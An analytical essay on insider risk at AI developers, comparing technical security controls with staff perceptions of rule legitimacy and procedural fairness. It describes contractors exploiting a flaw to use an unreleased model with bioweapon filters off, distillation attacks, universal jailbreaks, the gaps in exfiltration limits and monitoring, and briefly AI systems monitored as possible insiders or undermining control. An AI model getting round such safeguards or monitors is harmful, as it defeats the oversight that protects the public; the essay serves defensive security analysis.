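# Perceived legitimacy of security rules and insider risk inside AI developers

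## What AI developers protect, who counts as an insider, and the claim at issue

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold files and knowledge that rivals, criminals and foreign governments want, some of which could do serious harm if misused. Much of their security work is aimed at outside hackers, but employees, contractors and former staff have, or had, working passwords and know roughly where everything is kept. Insider risk is the danger that one of these people causes a loss, intentionally or accidentally. One view is that protection against it depends more on perceived legitimacy than on technical enforcement. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among staff that the security rules are rightfully binding on them. Technical enforcement means controls that make a forbidden act impossible, slow or visible, whatever staff think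 of the rule. Whether this view is right depends a good deal on what the company is protecting and from whom.

### Weights, secrets and dangerous knowledge

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in a very large file, and whoever holds the file can run and modify the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to secure this file and explained why it is worth stealing. Training requires a lot of computing power, data and accumulated technique. The study cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief gets the model without having to train it. Running it takes hardware, at a cost that RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent for about every 750 words. It also takes knowledge of the architecture, the model's structure, which the thief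 might be able to infer from the weights. The developer's monitoring and account bans don't apply to a copy running outside its servers, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been stolen.

Research secrets are the training methods, code and design insights that would help a rival build a comparable model. A rival that obtains them saves time and money but still has to buy chips, gather data and train the model. Research secrets are also much harder to protect than the weights. RAND left architecture out of its study partly for that reason. Architecture is a tiny amount of information compared with terabytes of weights, and it can leave over a network or "in the mind of an engineer". Many more people also need it for their daily work, whereas most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read the whole file. The best-documented insider case at an AI developer involves research secrets.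 In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Dangerous-capability information is knowledge of what harmful things a model can do, how testers showed it, or how the model's safeguards fail. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, as The Next Web reported, withheld it from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities. A reliable method for bypassing such a model's safeguards might fit on a page, and for someone who already had an account, it could be worth a good part of what the stolen weights are worth. Vaguer knowledge also has some value, since competitors and attackers learn something from hearing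 that a capability exists. Outsiders had already learned that much about Mythos Preview in March, when an accidental data leak revealed the unreleased model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Outsiders can also have a fair claim to dangerous-capability information, which is mostly not true of weights and training tricks. A regulator or the public may need to know that a model is dangerous, and silence may also suit the company.

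### Known thefts and near misses

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that ranked among the best of its day. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The two findings are compatible because a leak is not quite the same as a theft. Meta had been giving its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with early customers, before copies spread online. So the best-known leaks seem to have begun with people who had permission to hold the file.

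The nearest thing to a theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, a startup that helps other companies run AI models. In November 2026, Fireworks confirmed that intruders had reached "secrets [digital keys], datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated criminal group launched the first of two October attacks and that the second came through an outside cloud provider. The models were unfinished and belonged to customers, and the known culprits were outsiders. No confirmed public report that a leading developer's finished weights had been stolen appears to have followed by early December 2026.

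Two other incidents in 2026 resembled weight theft but apparently did not involve taking the weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that month that they succeeded partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The group could use the model, but nothing suggests that it had the weights. The other incident involved distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities without anyone copying the weights. In September, US security agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had done this on a large scale to Claude,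 GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Staff loyalty has little bearing on distillation, because the queries arrive through the same interfaces that ordinary users use.

It would be a mistake to take much comfort from so short a list. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place. People in the field behave as though the threat is real. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, a national strategy for deterring state theft or sabotage of AI assets came first. (Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI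 security, which they disclose.)

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person who has or once had authorised access and could use it to cause harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects official American definitions, which are broader than everyday usage. An insider can cause harm "wittingly or unwittingly" and without malice, even in the belief that the act is righteous. Contractors also count as insiders, as the Mythos episode illustrates.

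Insiders cause breaches for different reasons. A careless insider means no harm. For example, in March 2026 Anthropic exposed around 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its programming tool, but not its model weights. The company attributed the exposure to "human error" (Fortune, 2026). An aggrieved insider wants revenge, or at least to make a point at the employer's expense. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city control over parts of its network. A paid insider may have no quarrel with anyone and sells what a buyer wants, as the FBI official Robert Hanssen did when he sold counterintelligence secrets to Moscow.

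Other insiders answer to somebody outside. A recruited insider takes direction from an outside organisation, typically a foreign intelligence service, while a planted insider took the job in order to spy. The distinction can be hard to draw, as with Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who was already working for Cuba when she joined. A coerced insider acts under threat, perhaps to relatives abroad, and may hate doing it. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing job candidates.

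Another kind of insider discloses on principle, believing that the public or the authorities ought to know. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, and Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, are the usual examples. Someone who takes the same worry to a regulator may be making a protected disclosure, a report for which law or policy forbids retaliation. In that case, the company may not have suffered a security breach, even if it dislikes the disclosure.

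Motives are harder to assign than this sorting suggests, and anyone who sorts insider cases by motive from press reports should expect to get some wrong. The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage for the benefit of China and seven of trade-secret theft. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts and upheld the rest, having found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that his sentence was one day short of a year in prison. The jury and the judge heard the same evidence over an 11-day trial and still disagreed about whether he had acted for a foreign state.

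It is also uncertain how insiders compare with hackers as a threat. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort to counter. But only two were insider-threat specialists, and opinions varied widely on how feasible it is to bribe, blackmail or plant people.

RAND defines five security levels for weights by the attacker each level should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 professional criminals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop organised crime and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the leading state cyber services, and Level 5 their highest-priority operations. Each class of attacker can do everything the weaker classes can. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, estimated with the experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker,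 and assigned the matching defence to the lowest level at which the attack became realistic. An insider acting alone therefore belongs at Level 3, while one working for a capable state, with access to its hackers and money, belongs near the top. The levels do not cover research secrets or dangerous-capability information.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that legitimacy matters more than enforcement is really several claims stacked up:

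1. Technical enforcement leaves some people able to do harm.
2. Perceived legitimacy governs the conduct of those people more than fear of punishment does.
3. The insiders who cause serious loss are among those whom legitimacy can influence.
4. Fair procedure, in how a company makes and applies its rules, can produce legitimacy at an acceptable cost.

Enforcement almost certainly leaves gaps for research secrets, since no control can remove what an engineer remembers. Whether it does for weights is disputable, because a company could in principle arrange matters so that almost nobody can copy the file. Whether legitimacy works better than fear is an empirical question about ordinary people at work, and even a favourable answer would not settle much if the worst losses come from people who are not ordinary in the relevant way. The claim looks weakest here, because a planted agent does not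 care whether the access policy went through a fair consultation, though a tired, resentful or worried engineer may well care. A company could also agree with all the other points and still find that winning its staff over requires more openness or lost time than it can accept.

Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that legitimacy helps in ways that enforcement does not. Supporting the "more than" in the claim also requires at least rough estimates of how much each one helps.

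### An illustrative model

Suppose that:

expected breaches a year = people with access × yearly chance that each makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

An "attempt" here includes a careless act that could cause a loss. The figures below are invented to show how the parts fit together.

| Asset | People with access | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected breaches a year |
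|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 200 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Research secrets | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 18 |

That works out to one weight breach every 50 years and 18 breaches of research secrets every year. The inputs reflect the nature of the assets. Few people need the weights file, copying terabytes is conspicuous, and most staff would know it was a serious crime. Thousands may know something useful about training methods, and an "attempt" can be talking too freely over dinner with a friend at another company, which hardly anything prevents.

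Enforcement mainly lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while legitimacy mainly lowers the chance that someone makes one. Expected breaches depend on the product of the two, so halving either halves the breaches, and the choice between them depends on how far each can still be reduced and how hard that would be. For weights, better controls might plausibly cut the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.01, which would bring expected breaches down to 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years. Cutting attempts to a tenth would have the same effect, but staff already make only one attempt per thousand people per year, and it is hard to see how a company would lower that rate so far, or even notice that it had. Reducing attempts is more effective for secrets, where cutting the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 still leaves 16 breaches a year, while halving attempts leaves nine. On these numbers, the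 claim holds for secrets but not for weights.

A company can also reduce the number of people with access. Letting 500 people see a given secret instead of 2,000 would cut the 18 breaches to 4.5, if research could carry on that way. The terms also affect one another. Strict controls may deter people from attempting a breach or annoy them into attempting one, and colleagues who respect the rules are more likely to report something odd, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds.

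The model counts breaches but doesn't account for their severity. Most of those 18 losses would be small, but one stolen copy of the weights could be disastrous. Since 18 is 900 times 0.02, a weight theft would have to do 900 times the damage of an average leaked secret for the two risks to be equal. That ratio is not outlandish for an AI model that can help its holder attack computer networks.

Average success rates also hide differences between insiders that affect how much legitimacy can reduce breaches. The weights row implies 0.2 attempts a year. Suppose half come from agents of a foreign state, who succeed 19% of the time, and half from ordinary staff, who succeed 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 10%, and the expected total is still 0.02 breaches a year. If the company becomes so fair and respected that ordinary staff stop making attempts, while the foreign agents continue,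 attempts fall by half but expected breaches fall by only 5%.

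## How far technical enforcement can go without staff cooperation

Somebody has to run the computers, so technical enforcement will always leave a few people able to do harm. That matters only if there are many such people, or if what they could take is very valuable. A determined company can make the group quite small for model weights but not for research secrets, largely because a useful secret can be very short.

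### How the main controls work

The simplest control is to give fewer people access to the weights. Most researchers do not need to read the weights file, so a company can keep it on central servers, never on laptops, and have staff run experiments through an interface that returns the model's answers but has no function for exporting the weights. RAND calls such interfaces copy-resistant.

A few engineers do need direct access to the model weights file, for instance to move it to new machines. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024 for these cases. Nobody would have standing access. An engineer who needed the weights would give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval, then receive the narrowest workable permission for a limited time. The list was non-binding, though Anthropic said many of its security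 measures were already in place. Requiring two authorised people for a sensitive action is called the two-person rule, and nuclear sites also use it.

Encrypted computation protects the weights while the model is running. Encrypting a file on a disk is easy, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and the machine's administrators could then in principle read them. Some newer processors can run the model inside a sealed region of memory that administrators cannot read. The processor first sends the company's key server a signed statement identifying the software it has loaded, and the server releases the decryption key only if that software matches an approved version.

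Limits on outbound data cap how fast anything can leave the servers that hold the weights. Logging records who opened what and when, which makes misconduct easier to notice but doesn't block it. Anthropic's list also included decoys, such as fake model weights, which nobody has a legitimate reason to access. Compartmentation limits each person to the information their work needs.

All of these controls leave the company relying on somebody:

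| Control | What it stops | Whom the company still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Theft by anyone off the access list | Those on the list, and whoever edits it |
| Central storage | Loss of a copy from a laptop or a home | Server administrators |
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | The approver |
| Encrypted computation | Data-centre staff reading weights in use | The chip maker, and whoever approves the software and holds the keys |
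| Limits on outbound data | Fast copying of a very large file | Network staff who set the limit and grant exceptions |
| Logging | Access that nobody notices | Whoever reads the logs, and whoever can turn them off |
| Compartmentation | One person collecting everything | Each person, with their own share |

### A terabyte and a paragraph

The time it takes to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Take a weight file of one terabyte, which is a million megabytes, and a limit of one megabyte per second:

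1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Now take a 2,000-character description of a training method. At one byte per character, it comes to 0.002 megabytes:

0.002 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 0.002 seconds, or two milliseconds

Copying the weights out would take 11.6 days, so security staff have time to notice and cut the connection. They could not react in the two milliseconds it takes to send a one-page description of the ideas. To make the description take as long as the weights, the company would have to limit the connection to one character every 500 seconds (about eight minutes), which would make email unusable. Even then, an engineer could memorize the page and walk out with the ideas. The same is true of much dangerous-capability information.

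Limiting the output rate also has a drawback when used to protect weights. RAND assumed that commercial models must be constantly available online, which restricts how far a company can isolate the servers that run them. One group of servers might manage under a cap of a million characters a second, which is a lot of chatbot output. But a developer with many customers needs far more in total, and if it raised the cap a hundredfold, a terabyte of weights could be copied out in under three hours.

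### Why research secrets are hard to contain

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", which are roughly research secrets. These are very valuable because better methods greatly reduce the computing power that language models need. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the amount needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

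Model weights are a file, so a company can keep them in one place. A training recipe may exist at the same time in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so locking the code repository doesn't stop a developer from describing the recipe over lunch. The company also can't concentrate on a few large items, because an idea's value has little to do with its size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Participants in their study attested that an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

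The study drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They ranked human routes, including recruitment by spies and careless talk, as the top threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that employees' casual conversations and conference presentations are major risks "that technical controls alone cannot address". These are expert judgments, not a count of leaks, but calculations based on file sizes support the same conclusion. However, some secrets stay valuable for only a few weeks before rivals find them independently or move on, so a control that delays a leak may be enough.

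The study treats the problem as at least partly solvable. It describes five security levels for secrets, matched to the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. The lowest two cost little. At these levels, a company encrypts laptops, grants access by role, trains staff, follows a set procedure when someone leaves, protects whistleblowers, and shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it.

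Level 3, which is meant to stop insiders, is more demanding, and staff begin to notice the constraints. The company labels documents by sensitivity and sets up formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement. It bans personal devices for AI research and installs software that checks outgoing data and scans for unusual user behaviour.

At Level 4, the most sensitive secrets take two people or a team to open. Encryption separates the compartments, so a foreign agent who gets a job at the company should reach only one area of research. Level 5 would cut the most sensitive work off completely from outside networks, forbid remote work on secrets, restrict travel and provide living quarters on site.

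Many of these security measures depend on staff cooperation rather than technical enforcement. At Level 2, need-to-know sharing is an informal habit that researchers may not keep up. At Level 4, staff must report certain relationships, and the company will often learn of them only if they do. Rules at the higher levels extend so far into employees' private lives because no machine can inspect what people remember.

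The experts generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit of measures this disruptive justified the expense at a particular company. Compartments are especially awkward for AI research, which often involves combining ideas from different areas.

### What the companies promise about insiders

Anthropic has said publicly which insiders it does not claim to stop. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard protects models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, excluded from the standard's scope "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders compromised by a state. The explicit exclusion had previously covered only highly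 sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic defined the group by access rather than skill. It included anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Among staff, the promise therefore covered only those with no authorised way to reach those systems.

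The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. On this view, the relatively few employees who could steal the weights made no significant difference to the risk. This reasoning is fair for amateur weapon-makers but weaker for a foreign state, which could do harm with a stolen model without sharing it.

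In 2025 Anthropic said that the risk did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. By February 2026 it was saying that it could not yet provide that protection, an admission that enforcement leaves a gap even for weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) quotes the company's risk report from that month, in which Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

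The exclusion also led to an argument about who counts as an insider. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, while Claude's weights run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where senior people at those companies control the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment, and later said that the May exclusion dealt with Habryka's concerns.

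Another Anthropic representative took "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas other readers had assumed 50 to 100. The representative doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, but agreed to push for clearer wording. Official American definitions count contractors as insiders, which gives Anthropic's reading some support. Habryka's argument is still stronger on clarity, since an exclusion that might cover 50 people or 3,000 gives outsiders little idea of what the company is promising.

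In Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also plans a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including both people and its own AI systems. The plan is tied to a threshold at which AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

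Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for developers that reach this threshold. They should be able to argue strongly that even malicious employees with maximum access could not get significant help from their systems in causing a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot unconditionally commit to following it alone. On its own, it plans to watch insiders closely but does not promise to stop them.

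Version 3.4 also reduced the number of staff who see the company's complete risk reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Now Anthropic promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. This compartmentalizes information about dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and there may now be fewer of them. Under the policy, Anthropic gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and promises to protect them from retaliation.

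OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, calls for safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. The passage they quote from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concerns AI models that might undermine human control, not staff. Neither passage identifies a kind of human insider that the company expects to stop, or a control that would do it. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many employees and contractors hold each type of access, which would at least show how many people a company has to trust.

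### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives some idea of how these controls work in practice. Anthropic described what was probably the same event in its August risk report, although press accounts do not explicitly connect the two.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

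The contractors took no weights and did not reach customer data or the company's core networks. Letting people use a model without giving them its file seems to have limited the damage. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip rather than from its technical controls.

The Next Web also reports a larger lapse on the same platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate their answers. For eleven months, a setting meant only for internal use disabled the biological filters and logging for roughly 50,000 people. Because Anthropic had left these controls off, nobody had to bypass them. The workers generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but said the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely.

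### The people inside the controls

The best argument for enforcement is still that it works on people whatever they believe. A foreign agent and an engineer who merely finds the rules silly face the same limit on outbound data, and the company doesn't have to work out which is which. The company can also hire specialists to test a control by attacking it, but it has no comparable way to test what its staff privately think. Enforcement also protects staff, because a criminal or a foreign government has much less reason to threaten an employee if no employee can export the weights alone.

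Some staff are themselves part of the security controls. Administrators decide who has access, approvers decide whether a request is sensible, and colleagues notice when something looks odd. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that under a two-person rule, an approver who reads a request properly always spots a bad one. If approvers read nine requests in ten, one bad request in ten succeeds. If they read only half, because they are busy or think the process is just for show, five in ten succeed, so the failure rate is five times as high with the same software.

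Automation can reduce the company's dependence on staff cooperation. An AI system can search logs without the lapses of a tired or hurried reviewer. But people still choose what the system looks for, and someone has to act when it flags a senior colleague. Heavier monitoring may also antagonise the staff whose help the company needs.

The reply shows that enforcement needs some people to cooperate, but not that they must see the rules as legitimate. An approver might read every request carefully out of professional pride or fear of being sacked. The number of people whose cooperation is needed also differs greatly between assets. To protect its weights, a company might need reliable conduct from a few dozen administrators and approvers, and it can afford to vet them thoroughly, pay them well and check one person's work against another's. Protecting research secrets requires discretion from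 everyone who knows something worth repeating, including at conferences and at home, where the company has no controls.

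## What it means for staff to see a security rule as legitimate

Staff see a security rule as legitimate when they believe the company has a right to impose it. They may also follow the rule for other reasons. An engineer who says nothing about a training method at a conference dinner may believe the company has a right to ask for silence, or may think the method worth protecting, fear dismissal, feel loyal to the team or simply never talk about work. The company gets the same silence in each case, but what would lead the engineer to talk depends on the reason. A company that mistakes one reason for another may therefore be surprised by what its staff do later.

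### From Weber to Tyler

The sociologist Max Weber observed in the early twentieth century that rulers never rely only on self-interest, affection or ideals to secure obedience, but also try to make people believe in their right to rule. The criminologists Bottoms and Tankebe (2012), in *Beyond Procedural Justice*, point out that his definition of legitimacy is still easy to meet. Under it, a ruler is legitimate if people treat commands as valid and generally obey them, even if they obey out of self-interest or because they see "no acceptable alternative".

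The American psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006), described legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is "appropriate, proper, and just", so that they defer to it out of obligation. In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (2005), he described workplace legitimacy as the view that "the organization is entitled to have its rules and policies obeyed".

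An employee sees a security rule as legitimate if they believe that the company is entitled to impose it and that they therefore ought to follow it. They don't have to think the rule is good, and their sense of obligation shouldn't depend on whether anyone would catch them breaking it. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, on whom Bottoms and Tankebe draw, someone who truly consents to an authority agrees in advance to let its orders replace their own judgment, and so doesn't weigh each order individually.

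### Other reasons for following a rule

| Why the employee follows the rule | What might end it |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy: the company is entitled to ask this | The company ignores its own rules or treats staff unfairly |
| Agreement: the rule is a good one | A case in which the rule looks pointless |
| Trust: the leaders will act well | A broken promise, or new leaders |
| Loyalty: the team matters | A deadline the team can meet only by breaking the rule |
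| Habit: people here have always done it | A new job or a new tool |
| Resignation: resisting would achieve nothing | A safe chance to ignore the rule |
| Fear: breaking it would bring punishment | Nobody is watching |

Most people probably have several of these reasons at once. Legitimacy is easiest to confuse with agreement, which Tyler treats as a separate motive and calls value congruence, meaning that a rule matches the employee's own morals. He notes that people are harder to bring into line when they see nothing immoral in the forbidden act, and he gives illegal software copying as an example. Many security rules are like this. Hardly anyone thinks it wicked to open a work file on a personal laptop, so the company can't count on conscience and needs staff to accept its authority to decide. (Tyler also borrows a looser definition of legitimacy that includes "desirable" conduct, which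 rather lets agreement back in.)

Trust is an expectation about what somebody will do, while legitimacy concerns their right to hold power now. Bottoms and Tankebe illustrate the difference with nationalist West Belfast in the 1980s and early 1990s. Residents rejected the legitimacy of the police force, the Royal Ulster Constabulary, and did not expect it to treat them fairly. Yet they often reported burglaries so they could claim insurance, and trusted the police to handle those reports professionally. Similarly, an engineer might trust a security team to be competent and discreet and still think it has no right to inspect a private phone.

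### Whether surveys can tell legitimacy from resignation

Researchers usually measure legitimacy by asking people whether they feel obliged to obey. One European survey asked how far it was people's duty to "back the decisions made by the police even when you disagree with them". Bottoms and Tankebe object that a respondent could take "duty" to mean a moral duty, a legal one, or just "I have to do this". Someone who has given up resisting could truthfully give the same answer as someone who accepts the authority's right to decide. Prison researchers call this resigned obedience "dull compulsion". Prisoners may accept that someone has to run the prison, and that the current staff do, without believing that the staff have any moral right to their obedience.

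The British political theorist David Beetham thought that judging legitimacy takes more evidence than stated belief. He complained that a social scientist who looks only at belief "must always be taken by surprise" when people stop believing and take to the streets. His account of legitimacy has three conditions: those in power follow established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and people show their consent through their actions.

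An outsider could check whether a company's security team follows its own written policy, whether staff share the reasons behind it, and whether they do anything for security voluntarily, such as reporting their own mistakes. A confidentiality agreement that comes with a job offer is weak evidence of consent, even though Beetham counts entering into a contract as an expression of consent, because refusing to sign probably means losing the job.

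The objection is serious for surveys of staff, though probably less so than for surveys of prisoners. AI researchers can usually find other work, so those who reject the company's authority altogether can leave. An engineer who depends on the employer for a visa, or who would forfeit shares by resigning, has less choice. Almost nobody resigns over a single access rule, so even people with excellent job prospects may put up with rules they don't accept. They would do as they were told but volunteer nothing. Bottoms and Tankebe similarly expect the public to give the police much more information if people see the police as truly legitimate.

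### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

Everything so far concerns what people believe, and they can be wrong. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch distinguishes empirical legitimacy, which a rule has if the people under it approve of it, from normative legitimacy, which it has if it meets standards that give it moral authority. Staff at an AI company might wholeheartedly accept a rule against telling regulators about a dangerous model. That rule would have perceived legitimacy, and the secret might be very safe, but this wouldn't settle whether anyone ought to obey it. Staff can also reject a rule that deserves their obedience, perhaps because a manager they dislike announced it.

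A security team that waives rules for anyone who complains may become popular without gaining legitimacy. A prison governor asked researchers whether legitimacy was "just about pleasing the prisoners". They replied that this depended partly on whether wider society would morally support what the prisoners demanded. A request for civilised family visits would have that support, but an objection that patrols of the exercise yard invade prisoners' privacy would not. An AI company could apply the same test to staff complaints. Outsiders would probably sympathise with an engineer who objects to the company reading private messages, and much less with one who objects to a log of who opened the weights file.

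### Procedural justice

Tyler argues that an authority comes to be seen as legitimate mainly through procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how it makes and applies its rules. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice* (2012), traces the idea to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes in the 1970s. They recognised that people judge the courtroom procedure separately from the verdict. They argued that disputants see a procedure as fair when they can put their case to try to influence the decision. Researchers now call this voice.

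Employees also seem to separate the fairness of a process from the fairness of its result. In 1986 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg asked managers to recall an especially fair or unfair performance review and write down what made it so. Other managers then rated how important each factor was. Their ratings fell into two clusters, one about the process, such as consistent standards and a chance to challenge the review, and one about the result, such as whether the rating matched the work.

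In 1980, Gerald Leventhal broadened the idea beyond voice by proposing six rules for fair procedures. He had decisions about pay and other rewards in mind. *Examining employee computer abuse intentions* (Willison, Warkentin and Johnston, 2016) lists all six rules and applies them to employees who misuse their employer's computers.

Suppose a company wants to cut the number of people who can read its training code from 2,000 to 500. The security team could send an email on Friday evening and remove the access by Monday, or it could publish a draft policy and spend two weeks on it before making the same cut.

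| Leventhal's rule | What it requires | Weekend version | Two-week version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, and over time | Executives keep access they never use | Everyone faces one test: does your current work need the code? |
| Bias suppression | Decision-makers keep their own interests out of it | The head of one research group picks the 500 | Someone outside the research groups picks them |
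| Accuracy | Decisions rest on good information | The list comes from an old staff chart | The list comes from recent access logs, and managers check it |
| Correctability | People can get a wrong decision changed | There is no appeal | An appeal gets an answer within two working days |
| Representativeness | The process reflects the needs and outlook of everyone affected | Nobody asks the researchers | Each group, including the safety team, explains what it needs |
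| Ethicality | The process fits the basic moral values of those affected | The team reads private messages to judge who is reliable | The team uses work records only, and tells staff so |

Consistency here means that the same test applies to a vice-president and a new engineer, not that everyone gets equal access, since some people need the code and others don't. Representativeness does not require a vote. Tyler writes that procedures can respect voice and neutrality without wide employee participation.

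Leventhal's rules leave out how people hear about a decision. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, who were studying recruitment, argued that people also judge whether an authority treats them with respect and gives honest reasons. Greenberg later split this into two kinds of fairness, one for respect and one for explanation. *Fairness in Leader–Follower Relationships* (Matta and Frank, 2024) still lists them separately. If the Friday email calls the cut "routine maintenance" when the team suspects a leak, its explanation is unfair, however well the company chose the 500.

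Willison and colleagues left both out of their model. They reasoned that an employee who gets a fair pay rise by a fair process is unlikely to worry about how they were told. That is plausible for pay but less so for security, where staff often see only the announcement, not the process behind it. The security team may also be unable to give its real reason without tipping off a suspect, but it could still truthfully say that it has a reason it can't share yet.

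The fairer version leaves the code open for another two weeks. In the illustrative breach model used earlier, research secrets leaked 18 times a year when 2,000 people had access and 4.5 times when 500 did, so a two-week delay would add about half a breach on average (13.5 × 2/52 ≈ 0.5). It could add more if someone rushes to copy the code before losing access. In an emergency, the company could cut access first and hear appeals the next day, which would still satisfy the correctability rule.

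Staff are unlikely to thank the security team for the fairer, two-week version. Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015) quote other researchers who say that people notice justice only when it is missing, as a fish notices water. If they are right, a company that treats staff fairly may see little result except the absence of a dispute.

### From fair treatment to voluntary compliance

Tyler's theory is a causal chain. Fair treatment leads employees to see the company's authority as legitimate, and employees who see it that way follow its rules voluntarily. His explanation is that people read their treatment as a sign of their standing in the group. An employee who feels respected can safely identify with the company, and starts to treat its rules as their own responsibility. Researchers measure each stage by asking people about it:

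- For fair treatment, they ask whether procedures "allow employees to have input" and use objective information.
- For identification with the company, one item reads "When I talk about where I work, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'".
- For legitimacy, they use questions about duty, such as the one about backing decisions "even when you disagree with them".
- For voluntary compliance, they ask whether employees follow the rules "when no one is around".

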